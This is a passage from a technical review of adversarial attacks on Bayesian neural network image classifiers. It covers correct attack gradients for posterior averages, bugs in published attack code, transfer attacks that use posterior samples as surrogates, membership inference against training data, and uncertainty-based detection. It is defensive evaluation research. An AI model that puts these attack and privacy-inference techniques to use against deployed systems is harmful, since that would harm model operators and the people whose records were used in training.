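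## How the attack gradient of a posterior average should be computed

Carbone and colleagues reported that their HMC networks kept 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST under PGD, but Feng and colleagues measured 2 per cent when they re-ran the experiment. Feng and colleagues used a larger attack radius, but they also computed the gradient differently. In the original code, the gradient was exactly zero for a large share of the images. Standard software correctly differentiates the single loss of an ordinary network, but someone attacking an average of many networks must also decide at what point to take the average. A wrong choice weakens the attack without producing an error message.

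### Loss of the mean and mean of the losses

Suppose $n$ sampled networks give the true label the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Network $i$ has the loss $-\log p_i$, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the input is $g_i=-\nabla_x p_i/p_i$. The attacker can average the losses and differentiate the result:

$$\nabla_x\Big(\frac1n\sum_i-\log p_i\Big)=\sum_i\frac1n\,g_i$$

Alternatively, the attacker can average the predictions and differentiate the loss of that average. Since $\nabla_x p_i=-p_i\,g_i$, this gives

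$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big)=-\frac{\sum_i\nabla_x p_i}{\sum_j p_j}=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,g_i$$

The attack should use the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, because the operator classifies with that prediction. This gradient weights each network's loss gradient by the network's share of the total probability assigned to the label, whereas the gradient of the mean loss gives every network the same weight, $1/n$.

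For three networks with $p=(0.9,\,0.9,\,0.01)$, the loss of the mean gives weights of about 0.497, 0.497 and 0.006, while the mean of the losses gives each network a third. The mean of the losses therefore wastes a third of its weight on the last network, which is already fooled. The sizes of the gradients add to this waste. In a two-class problem, $g_i$ contains the factor $1-p_i$, which is 0.1 for the two confident networks and 0.99 for the fooled one. If the three networks' scores are equally steep, the fooled network accounts for 83 per cent of the total gradient length under the mean of the losses, but only 5 per cent under the loss of the mean.

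Maximising the mean of the losses can lead an attacker to choose the less effective of two changes to the image. Lowering the fooled network's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the mean of the losses by 1.54 but only moves the average prediction from 0.603 to 0.600. Lowering both confident networks' probabilities from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the mean of the losses by only 0.17, but it reduces the average prediction to 0.47, which is enough to change the answer in a two-class problem.

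Because the negative logarithm is convex, the mean of the networks' losses is never smaller than the loss of their mean prediction. Raising the mean of the losses therefore raises an upper bound on the loss that matters, but may not raise that loss itself. For this reason, Feng and colleagues call it the weaker attack for convex losses. The two gradients are identical when all the networks give the true label the same probability. In the vanishing-gradient theorem, every network fits the data points perfectly, so the choice of gradient makes no difference there. It starts to matter as PGD moves away from a data point and the networks begin to disagree. Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the two gradients are also identical for any loss that is linear in the outputs.

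### Expectation over transformation

The usual way to attack a randomised model is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against defences that randomly alter each image before classifying it. If $t$ is the random alteration and $f$ the classifier's output, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

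The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the average output by averaging output gradients over random draws. For a Bayesian neural network, the attacker draws random weights instead of random alterations. The equation justifies moving the gradient inside the average of the outputs, but not the logarithm in the loss. Code that averages loss gradients moves both inside.

Vadera and colleagues took this step in their attack on SGLD samples, but their memory-saving method also works with the correct gradient. The attacker still loads one network at a time, but keeps running totals of the probabilities $p_i$ and their gradients $\nabla_x p_i$, then divides the gradient total by the probability total.

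This ratio is exact if the attacker holds all the stored networks, but biased if the attacker estimates it from fresh posterior samples, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. With a single fresh network per step, the ratio is that network's own loss gradient, and over many steps these gradients average out to the gradient of the mean loss. So code that uses the correct formula can still follow the wrong gradient if it draws too few networks per step.

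Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, remove this bias. Write $G_M$ for the ratio computed from $M$ fresh networks, and let the number of networks double at each level, so that $M_\ell=2^\ell M_0$. The correct gradient is the limit of a sum of corrections:

$$\mathbb E[G_{M_0}]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\big[G_{M_\ell}-G_{M_{\ell-1}}\big]$$

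The attack picks a level at random, choosing high levels rarely, computes only that term, and divides it by the probability of picking it. The average of these results over many picks approaches the full infinite sum. To reduce the noise, the method computes the smaller-sample ratio on each half of the same draws and averages the two. The procedure assumes independent draws, which a single MCMC chain does not provide. It is less useful for FGSM and PGD, which keep only the sign of each gradient component, because the sign of an unbiased estimate can still be biased.

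Arce and colleagues tried their attacks on a network, sampled with NUTS, that predicts the quality of a wine from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker wanted to double the predicted quality and quadruple its variance. With the Euclidean length of the input change limited to 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9. The network had only three hidden units, or about 40 weights, so the experiment demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about image classifiers.

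### Errors in published attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind four papers that reported some form of robustness. In each case, the code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ (logits) into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Attack packages usually take logits and apply softmax themselves, but a Bayesian neural network has to apply softmax before averaging, so it outputs probabilities. The package then treats these as logits and applies softmax again. With ten classes, even a perfectly confident prediction becomes $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23, and the loss can only vary between 1.46 and 2.46.

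Feng and colleagues write that applying softmax twice weakens the attack. The effect may be small for sign-based attacks, because shrinking a gradient leaves its signs unchanged. With ten classes, the second softmax is so flat that the loss is nearly a constant minus the true label's probability. This loss is almost linear, and for a linear loss, the average of the loss gradients equals the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. In theory, applying softmax twice should therefore largely cancel the error of averaging loss gradients, and neither is likely to explain a robust accuracy of 97 per cent.

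Very large logits are a better explanation. Suppose the true class's logit is 200 higher than every other class's. The other classes then have probabilities of around $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds these probabilities to zero, and the gradient is zero too. FGSM and PGD then leave the image unchanged. Feng et al. found this problem, which they call numerical overflow, in the code of Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. They divided the logits by 100, which reduces a lead of 200 to 2, computed the attack on the rescaled networks, and tested the resulting images on the original ones. This test is valid even though the rescaled networks are a different model, because an image that fools the original model counts however the attacker found it.

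The 2020 results fit this account. Carbone and colleagues reported 96.0 per cent accuracy under FGSM for HMC on MNIST, and accuracy on clean images was 95.9 per cent in the re-run, so the original attack may have changed almost nothing. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) had encountered the same problem in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, with networks based on the work of Carbone and colleagues. The probability of the correct class was often effectively 1, so they could not compute gradients and switched to a loss that uses the logits directly.

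The account fits the 2022 results of Bortolussi and colleagues less well. Their PGD attack clearly worked on ordinary networks, and their Carlini–Wagner attack, which normally uses logits, did about as much damage to the HMC network as PGD did. Feng and colleagues give no corrected MNIST figure at the 2022 study's radius of 0.1, so part of the HMC network's resistance could be real.

The code of Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the spectral penalty in 2021, had different mistakes. It computed each attack gradient on one randomly chosen network instead of on the average prediction, and its PGD step size was far too large. Feng and colleagues give the step size as 10,000 in their text, but the code they reproduce has 100,000. With either value, every step moves each pixel to the edge of the allowed range, so PGD cannot make small improvements. Feng and colleagues reduced the step size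 to a tenth of the attack radius.

FGSM has no separate step size, so an error in the step size cannot affect its results. At a radius of 0.16, correcting the code lowered robust accuracy under FGSM from 44 to 24 per cent. This drop must come from using 20 networks instead of one and from removing the extra softmax, and the single network is the more likely cause. The errors made the penalty look more effective than it was, but even the faulty PGD attack had reduced accuracy to 11 per cent, which already showed that the network was vulnerable.

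| Study | Errors in the attack |
|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues; Bortolussi and colleagues | Averaged loss gradients, softmax applied twice, zero gradients from large logits |
| Wicker and colleagues | Averaged loss gradients, softmax applied twice |
| Jiaru Zhang and colleagues | One random network per gradient, softmax applied twice, PGD step far too large |
| Vadera and colleagues | Averaged loss gradients (according to their published formula), coarse PGD steps |

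The fourth study, a 2018 paper by Smith and Gal on detecting adversarial examples, also left its batch-normalisation layers in training mode. These layers rescale a network's internal signals. In training mode they use the statistics of the current batch, so the network's output for one image depends on which other images are in the batch.

### How many samples an attack needs

Using one random network per attack step can overstate robustness, most clearly in the case of *Adv-BNN* (2018), a method that trains a variational network on adversarial examples. Its evaluation used PGD with one new draw of the weights at every step. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test on STL-10 colour photographs with 150 PGD steps, but averaged the gradients of several draws at each step. Robust accuracy fell from 37.6 to 30.3 per cent at a radius of 0.035, and from 21.1 to 8.6 per cent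 at 0.07. An ordinary network trained on adversarial examples scored 30.6 and 10.8 per cent, so the Bayesian version's apparent advantage disappeared.

The comparison depends partly on the baseline, since Zimmermann tuned the ordinary network until it was more robust than the one in the original paper. But he averaged loss gradients, so an attack on the loss of the mean prediction might have lowered the Bayesian scores further.

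Däubener and Fischer explain why more samples help. Each network's gradient is a shared mean plus a random part, and averaging over $S$ independent networks divides the variance of the random part by $S$. If the mean gradient has length $m$ and each of the $d$ pixels has a standard deviation of $s$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the mean gradient is roughly

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+d\,s^2/S}}$$

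A value of 1 means the estimate points in exactly the right direction. For a variational network on Fashion-MNIST, the measured averages were about $m=0.52$ and $s=0.032$. With $d=784$, the formula gives 0.51 for one sample, 0.88 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Training a network of the same structure with a different objective made its predictions vary more ($s=0.096$), and that network would need about a hundred samples to reach 0.88. These are rough figures based on averages over many images, but they suggest that a sample size that suits one model may be far too small for another whose predictions vary more.

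Feng and colleagues used ten samples for each PGD step and found no need for more. The attack draws 400 samples over its 40 steps, and errors in individual steps partly cancel. Carbone and colleagues used 250 samples for every gradient, but their attack still failed because extra samples do not help when most of the gradients are zero.

The number of networks that the operator averages has little effect on robust accuracy. Däubener and Fischer varied this number from 1 to 100 while computing each attack from 100 separate draws. The variational network's accuracy on clean images rose from 83.0 to 85.2 per cent, but its robust accuracy rose only from 35.8 to 36.5 per cent. For a roughly linear model, the expected slope along the attack direction is the same however many networks the operator averages. Däubener and Fischer also argue that no number of attack samples lets an attacker fully match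 the operator's gradient, because the operator draws a different set. This mismatch does not arise if the attacker has the operator's stored MCMC samples.

### Attacking the mean weights

To avoid sampling, Däubener and colleagues set every weight of a variational network to its posterior mean, computed an FGSM attack on that one network, and used the resulting images against the full Bayesian average. The attack was about as strong as FGSM with five samples on MNIST and with seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 milliseconds for five samples.

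The shortcut worked only for FGSM. With PGD, the attack overfitted to the mean network, and the changes it found transferred poorly to the Bayesian average. PGD with one fresh sample per step was weaker than the FGSM shortcut, but PGD with two was generally stronger. The FGSM shortcut is therefore useful for quick comparisons between models but too weak to support a claim of robustness.

All of these networks were trained with variational inference, and the shortcut is riskier with MCMC samples. Two samples may compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights then combines units that compute unrelated features. Samples from one short chain may be similar enough for a meaningful average, but samples from separate chains or cycles generally are not.

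### Gradient masking and a test protocol

Most of these failures are cases of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They distinguish three types of masking, in which gradients are missing or wrong (for instance because of numerical instability), are random, or vanish or explode in very deep computations. The large logits of Carbone and colleagues are an example of the first type, and a PGD attack on one random network suffers from the second. If the average prediction is flat at the data point, its gradient is also masked, even though the computed value of zero is correct.

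Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks;
- an unlimited radius does not bring accuracy down to zero;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

The 2020 HMC results for MNIST showed at least two of these signs. FGSM lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD, and random perturbations lowered it more than either. A reader who knew the list could have suspected that the attack was flawed without reading the code.

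The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list does not cover every case and so cannot be conclusive, although researchers had begun to treat it as sufficient proof that a defence does not rely on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already made the same point themselves. A robustness claim therefore also needs attacks designed for the specific model. The protocol below combines the recommendations of Feng and colleagues, the warning signs, and checks that follow from the calculations above.

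1. Put normalisation layers in evaluation mode, but keep dropout and any other random component of the model switched on.
2. Attack the loss of the mean prediction. If the attack package expects logits, give it the logarithm of the averaged probabilities, since softmax turns this back into the same probabilities.
3. Check the loss on clean images that the model classifies confidently. It should be close to zero. With ten classes, a loss that never falls below 1.46 means that the code applies softmax twice.
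4. Record how many gradients are exactly zero. If there are many, compute the attack on rescaled logits and test the images on the original networks.
5. Run PGD from several random starting points with a step well below the attack radius, and increase the number of samples per step until robust accuracy stops falling.
6. Compare the result with FGSM, random changes and a gradient-free attack, then increase the radius until the model fails. If it does not fail, the attack is at fault.
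7. If the model still looks robust, attack a few fixed posterior samples as if they were an ordinary network, and run AutoAttack on the average.
8. For a claim about the posterior itself, measure accuracy on networks from a chain that the attack did not use.

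## What posterior samples have in common and how an attacker can use it

An attack computed on samples from one chain can fool networks from another chain only through what the two sets of samples have in common. What they share also limits how much averaging can protect against attacks, and an attacker may be able to find it without the operator's samples.

### Common and varying sensitivity

Take one image, and let $g^{(i)}$ be the gradient of sample $i$'s output with respect to that image. Like the attack gradients that Däubener and Fischer measured, it splits into a shared mean and a part that varies:

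$$g^{(i)}=m+v^{(i)}$$

Here $m$ is the mean over all the networks the sampler could draw. Averaging $n$ independent samples leaves $m$ unchanged and divides the typical size of the varying part $v^{(i)}$ by $\sqrt n$. The vanishing-gradient theorem gives conditions under which $m$ is zero perpendicular to the data surface. However, $m$ cannot be zero in every direction on every image, because the output of a classifier that tells a 3 from an 8 has to change when the loops of the 3 close.

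A linear model gives a feel for the sizes involved. The calculation is an illustration with numbers chosen to resemble MNIST, not a measurement on a real network. Suppose that $d$ inputs never vary in the training data, so that the weight on each one varies between samples with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The operator averages $n$ independent samples, which reduces the standard deviation of each average weight to $s/\sqrt n$. An attacker who holds those samples moves every unused input by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its average weight. The mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the average output moves by about

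$$\varepsilon\,d\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

With $d=500$, $s=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the attack lowers the output by 6.0 for one sample and by 0.6 for the average of 100. If the output is a two-class score that starts at 4 (a probability of 0.98 for the correct class), the probability falls to 0.12 for one sample but only to 0.97 for the average. Averaging helps a great deal in this favourable case, even against an attacker who has every stored sample.

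Now suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the variance of each weight is common to all the samples and only the rest varies between them. The attack then moves the average output by

$$\varepsilon\,d\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho=0.2$, the figure for 100 samples is 2.7 instead of 0.6, and adding more samples cannot bring it below 2.68. That is enough to overturn a score of 2.5 (a probability of 0.92) but not a score of 4.

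An attacker without the stored samples can draw $k$ others and attack their average. The signs of those average weights are informative about the operator's weights only through the common part, so the expected effect on the operator's average is

$$\varepsilon\,d\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}}$$

| Networks averaged | Operator's samples, nothing in common | Operator's samples, one fifth in common | Separate samples, one fifth in common |
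|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Keeping the weights secret reduces the attack's effect from 6.0 to 1.2 with a single network, but only from 2.7 to 2.6 when the attacker and defender each use 100 networks, so secrecy hardly matters in the second case. If the samples had nothing in common, an attack computed on separate samples would have an expected effect of zero.

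The figures in the table somewhat overstate what the attacker can do. Unused MNIST pixels are black and can only become brighter, so the attacker can exploit only the weights with the right sign. Accounting for this would halve every figure.

### How a chain adds to the common part

In the linear model, exact and independent posterior draws have $\rho=0$ for the unused inputs, because each weight keeps its mean-zero prior. A short chain does not reach $\rho=0$, because the data have no effect on an unused weight, and only the prior and the injected noise reduce its dependence on its starting value. With the SGLD update, this takes roughly $s^2/h$ steps, where $h$ is the step size. For $h=10^{-7}$, that is 25,000 steps when $s=0.05$ and about two million for a wider prior with a standard deviation of 0.45. Until then, all the samples share most of the starting value, so averaging them does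 not remove it.

Correlation between samples matters even after a chain no longer depends on its starting point. If 100 samples are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, the relevant figure in the table is 1.9, not 0.6.

Samples from a chain confined to one mode also share that mode's features, and averaging more of them does not remove these features. An attacker with the stored samples can exploit them, while an attacker whose own chain lands in a different mode can exploit only the features the two modes share. Cyclical sampling and parallel chains reduce the effect of features specific to one mode, but not of those common to all modes. Transfer attack experiments give an idea of how much the modes have in common.

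### Posterior samples as surrogates

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one network, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the target. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) used posterior samples as surrogates against ordinary networks. The attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and weight penalty, but does not know its weights and cannot query it. To the attacker, the target's weights are random because they depend on a random initialisation and random minibatches. Gubri and colleagues argue that these weights approximately follow the posterior, so the best attack lowers the probability of the correct label averaged over the posterior.

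The samples came from cyclical SGLD. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the full run had five cycles of 45 passes through the data and kept three networks from each cycle. PGD and related attacks then ran for 50 steps, each step using the gradient of one sample, so they took no longer than an attack on a single network. Each step follows the common part $m$ plus the varying part of one sample. Over 50 steps, the varying parts largely cancel and the common part adds up.

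At a radius of 4/255, an iterative attack computed on one ordinary ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image classifier) fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 on 47.8 per cent of the images. An attack computed on cyclical SGLD samples, with the same amount of training, succeeded on 78.7 per cent. If gradients cancelled across the posterior, adding samples should have weakened the attack.

Gubri and colleagues also counted how many independently trained networks an attacker would need to achieve the same success. On ImageNet, the attacker needed four to six, depending on the attack, and training them took 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computation as the sampling run. On CIFAR-10, about three to four networks were enough to match cyclical SGLD under iterative attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. When the limit was on Euclidean distance, even 15 networks were usually too few. This comparison is less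 informative, because they found that many of the ordinary surrogates had vanishing gradients under those attacks.

Samples from different modes and further samples from the same mode both helped. On CIFAR-10, starting a second cycle raised the success rate from 76.6 to 81.6 per cent, and sampling within that cycle raised it to 87.2 per cent. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from new cycles. The benefit on CIFAR-10 levelled off after about six cycles, which Gubri and colleagues tentatively attribute to correlation between samples.

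The attack also worked across architectures. When the surrogates had four architectures and the target had a fifth, attacks using cyclical SGLD samples fooled the ImageNet network EfficientNet-B0 on 79.4 per cent of images, compared with 49.7 per cent for ordinary surrogates trained for equally long. On CIFAR-10, however, the two kinds of surrogate did about equally well against VGG19, an older convolutional network (45.2 and 45.6 per cent). Using four ordinary networks per architecture, which took four times the training, raised the success rate to 59.1 per cent.

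Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, got higher success rates from a cruder posterior. They start with one trained network and place a narrow Gaussian around its weights, equally wide in every direction. Every attack step draws new weights from this Gaussian, so the attacker has an unlimited supply of surrogates. Li and colleagues then fine-tune the centre for ten passes through the data so that the networks around it also classify well. Training on many random draws would take too long, so each update considers only the worst nearby weights, which to a first approximation lie in the direction of the loss gradient:

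$$\Delta w^*=\lambda\,\frac{\nabla_w L}{\|\nabla_w L\|_2}$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, and $\lambda$ sets the distance between the centre and the weights where $L$ is evaluated. The update changes the centre to lower the loss at those weights. The final version also uses SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, Li and colleagues used a single ResNet-18 to craft attacks on six architectures. The plain attack succeeded on 43.1 per cent of images on average. Sampling random weights around the unmodified network raised this to 57.4 per cent, fine-tuning raised it to 79.0 and SWAG raised it to 83.4. On ImageNet at 8/255, the full method averaged 91.3 per cent against ten other architectures, compared with 27.7 for the plain attack and 72.3 for the best competing method.

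They also repeated the tests of Gubri and colleagues at 4/255. The table gives the success rates for surrogates built from a ResNet-50 against four other ImageNet architectures. The figures for one network and for cyclical SGLD come from Gubri and colleagues.

| Target | One ordinary network | Cyclical SGLD | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.3% | 65.1% | 77.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.4% | 61.5% | 80.3% |
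| MNASNet | 22.5% | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 12.8% | 31.1% | 61.2% |

"More Bayesian" is a doubtful description of what helped. A Gaussian around one network covers a single mode, and the width that worked best was found by trial and error, not inferred from the data. The largest gain on CIFAR-10, about 22 points, came from fine-tuning, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. A surrogate fine-tuned this way may have fewer peculiarities for the attack to overfit. Whatever the reason, a change to the image that fools many slightly different copies of one network often fools networks with a different design. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), randomises the input as well as the weights.

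Neither group attacked a sampled Bayesian average, so any conclusion about one is an inference. If ordinary training draws networks approximately from the posterior, as Gubri and colleagues assume, each of their targets is like a fresh posterior sample. An attack that fools four in five fresh samples at 4/255 would probably fool their average too. Gubri and colleagues concede that their assumption has empirical support but no definitive proof. Even if it is inaccurate, posterior samples probably share a large part of their vulnerability, because networks with different architectures and entirely different weights turned out to share vulnerable directions.

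Gubri and colleagues also checked whether cancellation explained the vanishing gradients that Carbone and colleagues had reported. On MNIST, between 60.6 and 86.6 per cent of the gradients of individual HMC and variational networks had vanished before averaging. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' later finding that very large logits made the computed gradients zero. Variational networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not have the problem, and cyclical SGLD samples had vanishing gradients less often than ordinary networks did.

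### Inputs that never vary in training

Even where the cancellation theorem holds and $m$ is zero at the data, the weights on unused inputs can harm predictions when those inputs change. This is because HMC leaves these weights at random values from the prior, while a weight penalty would drive them towards zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues measured the harm from large, non-adversarial changes.

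An HMC average of 20-layer networks beat a single ordinary network by over 5 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but scored only 44 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, against 69 for the ordinary network. On MNIST, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues ran a single HMC chain of 100 iterations on a small convolutional network. With a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, accuracy fell to chance when they brightened the digits or added fog, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, the HMC networks trained on MNIST scored nearly 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary ones.

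Rotating, shifting or shearing a digit did relatively little harm to the HMC networks, but noise did a great deal. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute this to linear relations between pixels in the training data, which noise is likely to break and geometric changes are more likely to preserve. Concentrating the posterior around its peaks made the networks more robust to some kinds of noise but less robust to other corruptions, with no significant improvement on average.

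This mechanism also limits the cancellation argument, because a ReLU unit turns some of the variation between samples into a common effect, as in the earlier example with one unused input. With $s=0.05$ again, if 500 unused inputs each change by 0.3, the input of a hidden unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.34. A ReLU unit whose input was zero before the change then outputs 0.13 on average. If the inputs change by 1, the full brightness range, the average output is 0.45. Using more samples does not reduce either average.

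PGD can find such an effect after a random start, but in this example the effect is small at ordinary attack radii. The covariate-shift results therefore show that posterior averaging can make a network less robust to large changes, but they are only indirect evidence about adversarial changes.

The same analysis helps explain why cruder Bayesian methods often cope better with corrupted images than accurate samplers do. Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout all stay close to networks found by optimisation, whose unused weights are near zero. An accurate sampler gives those weights the full spread of the prior. A sampler that starts from an optimised network and moves only a little may keep them small, which protects it from noise, but its samples then share more that an attacker can use.

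Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that narrows the spread directly. It gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian distribution shaped like the data:

$$w\sim N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\tau I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. In directions where the training images never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\tau$. With this prior, HMC did about as well as a deep ensemble for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gains were particularly large under noise. HMC was still worse than a single ordinary network on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, and the prior helped little with a convolutional network on MNIST.

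The experiments used corrupted images and new data sets rather than attacks. In the linear illustration, however, reducing $s$ from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the effect on a single sample from 6.0 to 0.6, the same reduction as averaging 100 independent samples. The prior cannot remove sensitivity in directions that the network needs for its task, and much of the common part found with the surrogates probably lies in those directions.

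### What the samples reveal about the training data

Posterior samples also share the same training data, and an attacker can use the samples to learn about that data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. For a medical or financial model, this alone may reveal something private. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low.

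Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, ran this attack on networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and with SGLD. They scored it by the probability that a random training record looks more like a member of the training set than a random test record does, so 0.5 means the attack is no better than guessing. On a data set of 1,000 German credit applications, SGLD lowered the score from 0.677 to 0.536. On images of breast tissue, the score fell only from 0.669 to 0.641. Averaging three SGLD samples made almost no difference in either case.

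Less overfitting probably explains most of the improvement. On the credit data, ordinary training reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set and 73 per cent on the test set, while SGLD reached 81 and 74 per cent. Dropout protected the credit data slightly better than SGLD did, with a score of 0.527. Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on the leakage, but it is weak. If no loss exceeds $B$, its main term is $\tfrac{B}{4}(e^{2B}-1)$. When half of the candidate records are members, the attacker's confidence can rise by at most 0.5, and the bound exceeds that once $B$ reaches about 0.7. The bound is therefore informative only if the networks never give a correct label a probability much below one half.

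An attacker who has the stored weights may learn more than one who sees only losses. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) points out that an earlier proof that the optimal attack needs only losses assumed a posterior that depends only on the training loss. That assumption suits an idealised SGLD sampler, but for networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the optimal attack needs the weights.

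Differential privacy gives a guarantee against any attack of this kind. A random procedure $A$ has it at level $\eta$ if replacing one record in the data $D$, to give $D'$, changes the probability of every set of outcomes $R$ by at most a factor of $e^{\eta}$:

$$P\big(A(D)\in R\big)\le e^{\eta}\,P\big(A(D')\in R\big)$$

Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) proved in *Privacy for Free* that releasing one exact posterior draw achieves $\eta=4B$ with no added noise if every record's log-likelihood lies between $-B$ and $B$ for every weight setting. Replacing a record changes the numerator of the posterior density and the normalising constant by a factor of at most $e^{2B}$ each. A classifier's log-probabilities are never positive, so they lie between $-B$ and $0$, and the same steps give $\eta=2B$.

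The guarantee is weak for a typical network. If every network gives every label a probability of at least 0.01, then $B$ is 4.6, and an outcome could be 10,000 times as probable with one person's record as without it. Ordinary networks have no such minimum, so the guarantee may not apply at all. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2023) replaces the bound on the loss with a limit on how fast the loss changes, but its version of the guarantee then requires a bounded set of weights, and a Gaussian prior does not bound the weights.

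A Bayesian average also needs more than one draw. The privacy levels of separate releases add up, so the factor of $10^4$ becomes $10^{400}$ for 100 independent samples, which is no protection. An operator can strengthen the guarantee by scaling down the log-likelihood and log-prior before sampling, but this spreads out the posterior and makes each draw less accurate. Wang and colleagues also describe a version of SGLD with enough added noise to protect the whole sequence of weights, although its samples are usually worse than an exact draw.

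Approximate sampling weakens the guarantee further. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, show that a sampler that converges to the posterior cannot stay private at a given level unless the posterior is private at that level. For Langevin samplers, including SGLD, they bound the leakage from the final state however long the chain runs, even when the energy surface has many local minima. Their bound for the whole chain grows in proportion to the number of steps. Releasing only the last network therefore gives a much better guarantee than releasing the whole chain, but it gives up the averaging that was the reason for sampling.

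## Whether posterior uncertainty reveals an attack

Defenders of Bayesian neural networks argue that even if an attack changes the predicted class, the sampled networks should disagree about the altered input, so the operator can reject it or pass it to a person. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, accepted that Bayesian networks give wrong labels under attack and proposed using their uncertainty to detect the attack. Detection is a weaker requirement than robustness, and it resembles the uncertainty condition that Gal and Smith set for an ideal classifier. Even a network with zero robust accuracy could still detect attacks, provided that the attacker cannot also lower the uncertainty.

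### Measuring uncertainty and detection

The entropy $H$ of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. For a posterior average, it splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb E_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the data uncertainty, is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and it is high for an ambiguous image such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. The second term, the model uncertainty, is the mutual information in Gal and Smith's condition, and it is high when each network is confident but they disagree. If two networks each give two classes probability 1/2, the total is 1 bit and all of it is data uncertainty. If one network is certain of the first class and the other of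 the second, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is model uncertainty.

Model uncertainty can miss an attack, even though it looks like the natural warning signal because a person finds nothing ambiguous about an adversarial image. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) points out that model uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty. If the average prediction gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 in a two-class problem, the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, so the model uncertainty is at most 0.08 bits. An attack that makes the average prediction confidently wrong therefore goes undetected by both measures.

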